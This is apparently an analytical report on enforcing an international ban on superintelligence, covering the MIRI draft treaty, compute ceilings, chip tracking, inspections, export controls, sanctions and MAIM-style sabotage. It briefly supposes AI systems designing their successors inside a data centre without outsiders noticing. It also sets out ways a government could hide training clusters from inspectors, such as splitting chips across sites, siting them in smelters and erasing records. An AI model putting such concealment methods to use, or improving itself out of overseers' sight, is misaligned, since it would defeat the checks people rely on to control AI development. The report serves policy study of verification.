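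Scher and colleagues take the threefold figure from research on language models that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. The sixfold figure is an assumption made here to show how much depends on the rate. Both could be wrong after a ban. The threefold rate comes from a period when researchers competed and published freely, so progress under a ban might be slower, but it might be faster if AI systems took over the research.

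The coalition could keep lowering its limits to match. At the threefold rate, the allowance of sixteen unmonitored H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and a fifth of a chip after four. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs. By the fourth year, inspectors would have to monitor good home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

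Lowering the limits would also require repeated agreement between rivals. Under the draft, a Coalition Technical Body would run the system from day to day, and its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and either country could refuse.

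### Restricting research

This is why the draft restricts research as well as hardware. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. More efficient chips make a data centre easier to hide because they use less electricity for the same work. Officials would classify each line of restricted research as prohibited or as controlled, meaning it may continue under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

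Inspectors would check compliance mainly by keeping track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier work. David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous computing budget. American and Chinese officials could interview such people, monitor when they change employers, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research.

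The draft also relies on checks on permitted training runs to detect forbidden research. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the code and data in advance, and could use only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had done restricted research. But this would catch only people who submit their code, and someone with a secret discovery would have a strong reason not to submit it.

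Research is probably the hardest part of the ban to police. A large project needs many people and chips, but Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Governments would also face legal difficulties at home. American law treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether that rule is constitutional. A similar rule for algorithms would affect far more people than the nuclear one.

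Even an imperfect restriction could add a lot of time. If it cut the annual improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold (an invented figure), a model that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP would take between 17 and 18 years, instead of four, to fit under the ceiling. The main threat to that delay is a single large discovery, which might come with little warning.

### Finding the chips

Detection would start with declarations. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster above the limit, move the chips into declared facilities where necessary, and hand over a register of their types, quantities and locations. Each country would then update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction; otherwise, a government could report chips as scrap and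 repair them elsewhere.

Inspectors would then compare the register with sales records. This is practical because the trade is concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. If Nvidia's records show that a company bought 5,000 chips and the register lists 4,000, inspectors can ask where the other 1,000 are. For new chips, monitoring would begin at the factory and continue until installation. Scher and colleagues think that even a classified government programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels.

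Smuggling is the main gap in this method. The paper estimates that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Sales records would show the first buyer of a smuggled chip but not its current owner.

Satellite images and electricity data can reveal undeclared data centres. A facility with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually occupies a large site, has its own electrical substation and gives off a lot of heat. The biggest need transmission lines that are visible even in commercial satellite images. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and also visible by satellite. It could also put the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter.

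Once inspectors have found the chips, they must determine what the owners use them for. In a declared facility, they could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat a sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between the chips, which would allow an owner to run an existing model but not to train a large new one, because with the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange data much faster for training than for inference. If inspectors could not be confident about how the chips were being used, the owner would have to switch them off.

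Monitors built into the chips might eventually replace many of these visits. Scher and colleagues expect it will take another two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a capable state. Until then, inspectors would have to enter the facilities, but the draft allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites. Governments may not sign without that concession, but a secret state project would be likely to hide at one of those sites.

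People are the remaining source of information. A data centre needs builders, cooling engineers, suppliers and researchers, and some of them may share the fear that led to the ban. The draft would cancel any secrecy agreement that stops them from reporting a breach, treat retaliation as itself a breach, and offer asylum to informants and their families. But asylum helps only those who can leave the country, and a government running a secret project could choose loyal staff and watch their relatives.

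### How large a project could stay hidden?

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The table shows these estimates, along with how long each cluster would take to reach the ceiling, how much it could compute in a year, and the date by which governments should have registered it under the draft's timetable.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP in one year | Registration due | How hard to find |
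|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 3 × 10²⁷ | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 × 10²⁶ | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 × 10²⁵ | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 3 × 10²⁴ | Day 100 | Starting to become difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 5 × 10²³ | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging |

The times hold if each chip sustains about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a rate that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. At a more cautious 4 × 10¹⁴, each run would take two and a half times as long. Except for the very largest clusters, the registration dates fall at about the time an illegal run would reach the ceiling, so if a government kept to the timetable, a secret run would have little time to go far beyond the ceiling.

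The most worrying breach would be a hidden cluster of around a thousand chips. Satellites and power data would be of little help in finding it, because the chips themselves draw only about 0.7 megawatts, about as much as many factories use. In a year they could perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations, thirty times the ceiling and more than GPT-4's 10²⁵ milestone. A major state could easily afford them, and one per cent of the lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China would be enough. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and spies to find them.

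A thousand chips could not match the largest commercial projects, however. At the same rate, they would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and each additional month would give an informant another chance to come forward. A site with 10,000 chips could reach that total in under four months but would be much easier to see. These are the drafters' judgements, and no inspectorate has tested them against a government determined to hide something.

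A project could also split its chips among many small sites. Sixty-three groups of sixteen would contain just over a thousand chips, and each group would be small enough to escape monitoring if it were independent. The draft addresses this by counting chips as one cluster if they work together on a task, wherever they are. It also limits the memory of an unmonitored group, which makes scattered training harder. Detecting that separate groups were working together would still be difficult, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a research report on the problem in April 2026.

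A government could also break the ban openly, by throwing the inspectors out of a declared facility and starting to train. With 100,000 chips, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days. This would be easy to detect, but other governments would have less than two weeks to respond. The draft would let the coalition limit chip production, partly to keep such a stockpile small.

### Inspections and the American and Chinese vetoes

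A country that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a place that nobody has declared. The procedure has five steps:

1. A party presents credible information to the Executive Council.
2. The council decides by consensus whether to inspect.
3. The host country must grant access within 24 hours of the decision.
4. In the meantime, other parties may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles that leave it.
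5. A team acceptable to both the accuser and the accused carries out the visit.

The owners of an illegal cluster could not remove a thousand chips unnoticed in twenty-four hours while foreign officials were searching the lorries, but they could stop a training run and erase the records. Inspectors might then find the cluster without learning what the owners had trained on it. No country would have to accept more than twenty challenge inspections a year unless the council raised the number.

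The council's decision is the weak point. The United States and China are its first members, and every decision to act needs both, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could also protect a friendly country, or block a formal finding that the agreement had been broken. The inspection rules would therefore work best against countries with little power over the council, while the two with the most capable AI industries could exempt themselves.

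In an earlier version of the draft, published with If Anyone Builds It, the council had fifteen members with one vote each, and a majority could order an inspection, so neither Washington nor Beijing could have blocked one alone. The later version gives up that protection, but the two governments might be more likely to sign it, since neither would want a group of other states to be able to send inspectors to its military bases.

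Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese intelligence to make up for the veto. Each country would run its own verification effort, using satellites and spies, and the Technical Body would have to pass on everything it learned. The veto also does not apply to the continuous monitoring of declared sites. If China blocked a visit to an undeclared site, the United States would at least know that it had refused. But a refusal is weak evidence of guilt, because a government might be protecting a military secret unrelated to the ban, and the council could not authorise inspectors to find out.

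### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even when a detection system is good, most of the sites it flags can be innocent if violations are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that intelligence agencies are watching 200 suspect sites in one country and that exactly one houses an illegal cluster. If their methods flag a guilty site 90 per cent of the time and an innocent one 5 per cent of the time, they will probably flag the guilty site, but they will also flag about ten innocent ones on average.

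- Expected correct alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- Expected false alarms: 199 × 0.05 ≈ 10
- Chance that a flagged site is guilty: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 9.95) ≈ 8 per cent

Even if a detection method cleared 95 per cent of innocent sites, more than nine in ten of the sites it flagged would be innocent. It would also have a one in ten chance of missing the real violation.

Inspections make these odds manageable. With a limit of twenty visits a year, inspectors would need at least ten years to visit all 200 sites, but they could visit the eleven or so that the method flags within one year. A false alarm would then lead to a day's visit and some embarrassment. If a government could not inspect and attacked instead, it might start a war over a building that was complying with the ban.

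A second detection method would reduce false alarms if it made different mistakes from the first. Suppose that it was as accurate as the first and independent of it, and that agencies acted only on sites flagged by both. The chance that a site flagged twice was illegal would rise to about 62 per cent, but the chance of missing an illegal site would also rise, from 10 to 19 per cent. Heat images and electricity records are not independent, because an aluminium smelter looks suspicious in both. An informant's report and a sales record would make a better pair.

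The problem would grow as the limits fell, because few buildings could house 100,000 chips but many could house 1,000. With 2,000 suspect sites instead of 200, and still only one violation, the same method would raise about a hundred false alarms, and a flagged site would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being the real violation. Inspectors would need five years to visit them all.

### Does deterrence need a precise line?

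Several critics of MAIM, the proposal for mutual sabotage, have objected that it has no red lines, so a government could not know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is a red line, and that a deterrent can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has seemed willing to test the threshold. Laws also work despite relying on imprecise words such as "reasonable".

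Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to act against "AGI" would be useless, because nobody would know what the term meant. They expect rivals to start with a loose understanding and clarify it through talks, using limited sabotage as a last warning if the talks fail.

Leaving the limit vague has some advantage, because a government unsure where the line is may keep further away from it. With a precise limit, developers know how far they can safely go, and some would train a model with 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP to stay just under a limit of 10²⁴. That is partly why the MIRI draft needs its band of monitored training.

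But the comparison with cyberattacks overlooks how hard a breach could be to detect. A power grid failure is obvious, even if people argue about who caused it and how to respond. AI systems could begin designing their successors inside an ordinary data centre without anyone outside noticing. Rivals would then be unsure whether a breach had happened, as well as what counts as one. The legal comparison also has a weakness, because it relies on a court to decide what is reasonable, and no court has that authority over the United States and China.

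Jason Ross Arnold, another critic of MAIM, is mainly concerned about observability. He argues that if states cannot see how far a rival has got, a sudden advance may surprise them, and that the uncertainty itself is destabilising. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal at least includes transparency measures to reduce the uncertainty. The reply is fair as a comparison with an unregulated race, but it does not show that a state could tell when to carry out its threat.

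Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that AI companies' security is so lax that capable states can already find out what the companies are doing. That may be right for now, but companies have good reasons to improve their security, including the risk that someone steals a dangerous model. Better security would make it harder for foreign governments to monitor the companies, unless the governments had agreed on inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect the more stable forms of MAIM to include verification.

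Vagueness does the most harm to assurance, the promise that a state which complies will be left alone. Under the MIRI draft, a hospital that trains a diagnostic model with 10²¹ FLOP knows that it is within the rules, and so does its government. If the red line is recursion, a company that has automated 80 per cent of its research cannot be sure whether it has crossed the line, and its government cannot know whether stopping there would prevent an attack.

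## Economic pressure and control of the chip supply

A government that discovered a rogue project would probably try economic pressure before sabotage or force. The United States is well placed to apply it, because a frontier project needs thousands of specialised chips and American law already controls who may buy most of them. But those controls are much less effective against a project that already has its chips.

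### Who controls each stage of the supply chain

Only a few companies make the things an AI project has to buy. Most of the market positions below come from Scher and colleagues.

| Stage | Who controls it | How American law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia designs most AI chips; AMD is its main American rival | Both need licences to sell to restricted buyers |
| Fabrication | Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors | Through American technology used in its factories |
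| Lithography | The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | Through American technology in the machines, alongside Dutch export licences |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | Two or three companies, mainly South Korean | As a controlled product in its own right |
| Cloud access | Data centre operators in many countries | Through conditions on the chips they buy |

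Scher (2025) guesses in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that about three factories make the processors for all AI chips. Japan has no single company as dominant as ASML, but Japanese firms supply much of the equipment and most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use.

American law reaches foreign companies mainly through the foreign direct product rule. If a factory in Taiwan uses certain American technology, software or equipment, its advanced chips fall under American export controls even if they never enter the United States. The Commerce Department kept the rule's worldwide scope when it revised its chip controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

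The revision also makes it harder to order chips through a front company. A factory must treat an advanced processor as a restricted data centre chip, which may need a licence, unless the designer has official approval or meets conditions that depend partly on where it is based. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers cannot meet these conditions, even though Israel is an American ally, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption.

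American officials cannot police warehouses in Malaysia, so they rely on the threat of lost trade. The Commerce Department may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and may add the companies involved to its trade blacklist, the Entity List (Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026)). The threat works as long as the company or country values American technology and customers more than the forbidden sale.

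### Renting chips abroad

A project that cannot buy chips can rent them in another country and use them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after Washington restricted sales to China, partly because data centres in those four countries served Chinese customers.

The November rule targets this trade. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from certain countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). The rule covers companies from 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

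This limit is far too loose to enforce the MIRI draft. If each chip ran at an optimistic 10¹⁵ operations per second, 750 H100s would reach the draft's training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about fifteen days. A customer could also rent from several unconnected data centres and stay under the limit in each.

The rule would also not cover a rogue project in most friendly countries. The Biden administration had planned to license exports of AI chips to every country, but the Trump administration never enforced that plan and repealed it in the same November rule. Existing controls are meant to keep computing power away from America's rivals, so to enforce a ban on superintelligence, Washington would have to return to something like worldwide licensing and apply limits at home as well.

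### How long a project could run on the chips it has

The Commerce Department can block a project's next shipment of chips, but the chips the project already owns will keep working. Blocking shipments therefore matters only if the project needs more computing power than those chips can provide.

Estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely. SpaceDaily reports that a Meta study found that 9 per cent fail each year, and that some sceptics of the AI boom think the chips stay useful for only two or three years. Cloud companies used to assume that chips and servers would last about six years, according to the South China Morning Post (2025). The blogger Sean Goedecke collects evidence that the chips last longer, including Google's claim that some of its eight-year-old AI chips are still in full use.

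Much of the disagreement over how long AI chips last is about when they stop being profitable. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so a company short of power may scrap an old chip that still functions. A government determined to build superintelligence would keep running it, so for enforcement the physical failure rate is a better guide to a chip's lifespan.

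Several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained roughly 10,000 H200s, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The H200 has about the same peak computing power as the H100. If a project with 10,000 H200s could get no replacements and lost 9 per cent of its working chips each year, it would have about 7,500 left after three years. The table shows how long it would need for training runs of different sizes, again at 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip.

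| Training run | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Just under 4 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 3.8 years |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | Never |

The project's chips would perform only about 3.3 × 10²⁷ operations before they all failed, too few to finish the largest run. But if better algorithms kept cutting the computing needed for a given model threefold a year, a model that once took 10²⁸ FLOP would take about 2 × 10²⁶ after three and a half years. The project could wait until then and train the model on its remaining chips in another year. Denying the project chips would therefore delay it by about four and a half years, and could not delay it much longer without limits on research.

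Nobody knows which of the compute levels in the table would be enough for superintelligence. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough, an embargo imposed after a breach would come too late. This is a good reason for the MIRI draft to deny chips to countries outside the agreement from the start, even if they have done nothing wrong.

A data centre's owner can immediately cut off a customer who rents its chips, so a rogue project that relied on rented chips could lose all its computing power in a day.

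### What the controls have achieved against China

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the best available test of whether a country can be denied chips, although China is unusually capable.

**Smuggling.** Smugglers had brought an estimated 100,000 or more H100s into China by late 2025. More recent claims concern Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips that Washington does not allow China to buy at all. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips to develop their latest models. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" of Blackwell hardware in the published weights of leading Chinese models.

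These findings do not prove smuggling, because the developers could have rented the chips abroad. The Commerce Department now says that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, but its earlier rules did not expressly mention them. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

A country much weaker than China would struggle to smuggle in 100,000 chips, since it would have less money and fewer companies to buy them through. It might still get 1,000, enough for the kind of hidden cluster that inspectors would find hardest to detect. Renting chips abroad would be less dependable, because a foreign operator or government could cut off access as soon as it became suspicious.

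In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The rules that followed required testing in the United States and capped sales to China at half of what American customers received. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) alleges that some of Nvidia's license applications relied on possible smuggling fronts.

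Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none had arrived by May, and that in July a Commerce official described shipments as very few. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the three months to 25 October. At the 2025 price of an H100, about $31,000, that would pay for about 77,000 chips, less than a tenth of the 879,000 approved. In November Nvidia announced, without explanation, that it had stopped shipping them.

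China itself had blocked many of the deliveries. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales figures unless the company had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold. Even so, Beijing's reluctance to admit the chips suggests it was willing to give up computing power now to protect its own chipmakers.

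A weaker country would have less to offer Washington in return for a similar exemption. But a dangerous number of chips could easily escape notice in ordinary trade. The Commerce Department approved 4,000 chips for the carmaker BYD, less than half a per cent of the total. Used together for training, they could reach the MIRI ceiling in about three days.

American restrictions gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. In late 2025, Huawei's Ascend 910C was still slower than Nvidia's best chips but increasingly good enough for commercial use, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. A country with no chip industry could not replace imported chips with its own in time to matter. Scher and colleagues think that if existing chips and factories were taken out of service, a country might need a decade or more to build the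 infrastructure for superintelligence.

**The gap in AI models.** After three years of controls, Scher and colleagues judged that the leading Chinese company was only about six months behind the American frontier. Nobody knows how small the gap would have been without the controls, so its size doesn't prove that they failed. If Chinese developers trained their best models on American chips, the gap is also weak evidence of what they could do without them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". A weaker country would start further behind and have fewer researchers to help it catch up.

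The controls seem to have made large projects in China slower and more expensive without stopping them. In a poorer country, they could probably stop a project that needed 100,000 chips but not reliably stop one that needed 1,000.

### Sanctions and trade restrictions in the MIRI draft

Under the draft, except in emergencies, governments are expected to try trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before resorting to cyberattacks or force. If the Executive Council finds that a member has broken the agreement, it can also require the member to give up AI hardware.

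Asset restrictions and visa bans can target the people responsible, for example by freezing an executive's foreign bank accounts or stopping officials and their families from travelling. But a visa ban on everyone involved could backfire, because frontier AI depends on a small number of skilled researchers, and other countries should want them to leave a rogue project. The draft's offer of asylum to informants would work better if governments aimed visa bans at the project's leaders, so that its engineers could still leave.

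Broad sanctions take months or years to hurt an economy, while a project with enough chips could finish a large training run in under two weeks. The harm from sanctions must also outweigh what a government expects to gain, and North Korea kept its nuclear weapons programme despite years of sanctions. A leader who expects superintelligence to bring military dominance may accept a recession to get it. Sanctions would have a better chance against a project in its early stages, or a company whose investors want it to sell abroad.

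Countries outside the agreement would face trade restrictions even if they had no AI project. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and could sell them other advanced chips only with authorisation and tracking. Even between members, the draft would require the Executive Council's unanimous approval for equipment sales, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Its factories could produce AI chips for many years, whereas the chips themselves typically last a few.

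A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues also suggest chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew their licences. A country that left would then lose the use of its existing chips even if it refused to surrender them. But this would work only for chips built that way, and few governments would buy them if Washington alone could switch them off.

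### What members would get in return

The main incentive to join the coalition is the right to own AI chips. Members could keep large clusters under monitoring, use them to run existing models, and buy more chips, with the coalition approving purchases by default. Scher compares this with the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons could still have nuclear power.

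This is a good offer for a country that mainly wants AI for its hospitals and businesses. The country would receive a secure supply of hardware in return for not building superintelligence, which it probably could not have built anyway. The offer is much less attractive to a country that wants superintelligence for military power.

Access to existing AI models is a weaker incentive because developers have already published many of them. A country outside the agreement could download one and run it on a few chips. The draft would also let non-members rent monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest the coalition could ban this if necessary.

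Allowing the rentals would reduce the benefit of joining, but it could still be justified. A country that could rent the computing power it needed would have less reason to smuggle chips or build factories. It would also depend on a service that the coalition could withdraw, which would give the coalition leverage over countries that refused to join.

### Could Washington do this alone?

The simplest way for the United States to act alone would be to stop its own companies from building more powerful AI. Scher and colleagues think this might gain about six months, based on 2025 data comparing the best models from each country. But that is only the time China would need to catch up to where the American companies stopped. Nobody knows how much longer it would then take to build superintelligence.

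If China joined an American halt but nobody enforced it elsewhere, the next competitor would, by one estimate, probably catch up in a couple of years. China's participation could therefore gain far more time than an American pause alone, and most of the countries outside the ban would be easier to coerce than China.

The United States could combine a pause with a complete chip embargo on China. That would probably gain more than six months, but the evidence does not show how much more. It would also invite retaliation. China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures after the much milder November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

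The cost to American companies would also rise. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue because it has so many other orders waiting. But a ban on large training runs would remove some of those orders, so the company would have a stronger reason to lobby for foreign sales just when Washington wanted to stop them.

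An embargo would also need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington legal power over their companies, but using it against an unwilling ally would be risky. Cutting TSMC off from American technology, for example, would endanger America's own supply of advanced chips. Persuasion worked in 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, let ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China lapse. To enforce a ban, Washington would be asking these governments to give up sales to many more countries, including some that pose no military threat to them, so they would have to believe that superintelligence was dangerous wherever it was built.

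Even with full cooperation, denying chips to other countries gives them a reason to build their own supply. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials allowed H200 sales partly because they feared that a complete ban would speed up China's move to domestic chips. By selling the chips, Washington would keep some influence over Chinese companies but also help them train better models. An embargo would slow those companies for now at the risk of making them independent later. That risk would be worth taking for the United States if superintelligence were two years away, but if it were fifteen years away, China might have time to replace its foreign suppliers.

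A country too weak to build its own chip industry could then buy from China. Chinese chips would not have to match Nvidia's, because a project could make up for slower chips by using more of them. An American embargo on such a country would work only while China had no chips to spare or chose not to sell them.

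## Sabotage and military force as the last resort

Sanctions may work too slowly to stop a project that already has enough chips, so other governments might have to damage it instead. The MIRI draft and MAIM both allow for that. The draft has written rules on who may attack and when they must stop, whereas MAIM relies on what each state expects its rivals to do.

### From complaint to attack under the MIRI draft

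Article XI of the draft deals with disputes between members. Scher and colleagues modelled it on the Chemical Weapons Convention but made it faster:

1. A member that suspects another notifies it, the director of the Coalition Technical Body and the Executive Council.
2. The suspected country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
3. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, it can ask the council to help settle the matter, for example with a challenge inspection.
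4. If the council finds a breach, it can order extra monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

The chemical weapons treaty allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues cut this to five and suspect that even five may be too long. They have reason to worry, because a project with 100,000 chips could be about two-fifths of the way through a run of 10²⁶ FLOP before its government had to explain itself.

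Under Article XII, however, any member may act on its own, without waiting for the council, and take Protective Actions such as cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The member needs "credible evidence" that a state or company is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. The target can be inside or outside the agreement, including a country that has formally withdrawn. The response must be "necessary and proportionate".

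The draft permits an attack earlier than it seems to. It presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is dangerous, so a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would qualify, even though that is less compute than DeepSeek-V3 took to train. An airstrike on such a run would be hard to call proportionate, but the attacker makes the initial judgement.

The draft requires governments to treat Protective Actions as a last resort, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". That exception is large, because a training run may last less than two weeks. Governments may not use an attack to change a regime, take resources or pursue wider military aims, and they may not annex or permanently occupy territory. They must limit harm to civilians, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

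The attacker must also publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits. It must explain the purpose of the attack, identify the targeted activities and equipment, and commit the attacker to stop once stated conditions are met. It does not have to include the evidence. An attack must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the project's chips are verifiably gone, or when the attacker decides that the danger has passed.

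In return, members promise not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. A nuclear power would be making an extraordinary promise, since it would be agreeing in advance to accept an airstrike on its territory. In practice, its government could avoid the obligation by denying that the attack was measured.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unspoken. They spell it out because they consider it essential to deterring a breach, and because this lets them write limits on the use of force.

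### Who would judge the evidence?

After an attack, the Executive Council reviews whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it wasn't, the council can impose the same penalties on the attacker as on a country that broke the ban. But the United States and China could each veto such a ruling, just as they could veto a challenge inspection. The table shows how this veto power would affect different disputes.

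| Accused | Attacker | Could the council find a breach? | Could it condemn an unjustified attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | United States | No, China could block it | No, the United States could block it |
| Another country | United States | Yes, if both agreed | No, the United States could block it |
| China | Another country | No, China could block it | Yes, if both agreed |
| Another country | Another country | Yes, if both agreed | Yes, if both agreed |

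The outcome would be the same if the American and Chinese roles were reversed. Either power could therefore attack anyone without facing formal censure, and neither could get an official ruling against the other. The procedure works properly only when the accused and the attacker are both weaker countries, which are the least likely to have a frontier project or the means to bomb one.

A government can act sincerely and still be wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, even though it had evidence from satellites, defectors and months of inspections. A government deciding whether to attack a suspected hidden data centre might have less evidence than that, and less time to assess it.

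The earlier version published with If Anyone Builds It handles this better, because a majority on its council could rule against any country, even a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The council would also report every Protective Action to a conference of all members. A great power might ignore the ruling, but other governments would at least have a judgement that neither the attacker nor the accused had written alone.

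### The MAIM ladder

MAIM has no council, evidence standard or review. A state attacks when it decides that a rival's project has become too dangerous, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that any rival could make that decision. The most frightened government would in effect set the limit for everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on a ladder of responses, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

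| Rung | What the attacker does | What the target would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns how far the project has got | Probably nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Slows the project or spoils its results | A fault that could be an accident |
| Open cyberattack | Visibly disables a data centre or its power supply | An attack, though perhaps not who was responsible |
| Physical attack | Destroys a data centre or its power plant | Open use of force |
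| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | A growing conflict |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, a Lawfare podcast by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), Hendrycks calls them "pretty needless" because an attacker could disable the power supply instead. He and his co-authors want governments to improve their ability to sabotage AI projects with cyberattacks, partly to avoid having to bomb them.

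They point out that training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, which helps an attacker hide cyber sabotage. But this unpredictability also makes it harder for the attacker to know whether the sabotage worked, a drawback they do not discuss. A government that could not tell might keep escalating after it had already done enough damage.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. In their view, a project big enough to build superintelligence is too big to hide, and rivals have both the means to damage it and a strong reason to do so. Any government planning such a project should therefore expect sabotage, whether or not anyone has signed a treaty, and states only have to recognise this for deterrence to work.

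That last condition is demanding. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think China was considering the idea yet. This is compatible with calling MAIM the default if MAIM means only that data centres are vulnerable. But vulnerability deters a project's leaders only if they expect an attack. By that test, MAIM was a forecast in 2025, and the claim that it was the default was overstated.

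### Why keep data centres remote and unprotected?

During the Cold War, the superpowers placed missile silos and command posts far from large cities. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to do the same with large data centres, so that an attack on one would not kill many civilians. If a data centre shares a power plant with a city, an attacker who disables the plant also cuts power to homes and hospitals, which makes the victim more likely to retaliate.

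Putting data centers in remote places is easier for training than for serving customers. A company can train a model in a desert, but customers want quick responses, so it has reason to keep some of its chips near them. Companies also use the same chips for both purposes, so a government could not make every dangerous site remote without disrupting ordinary services.

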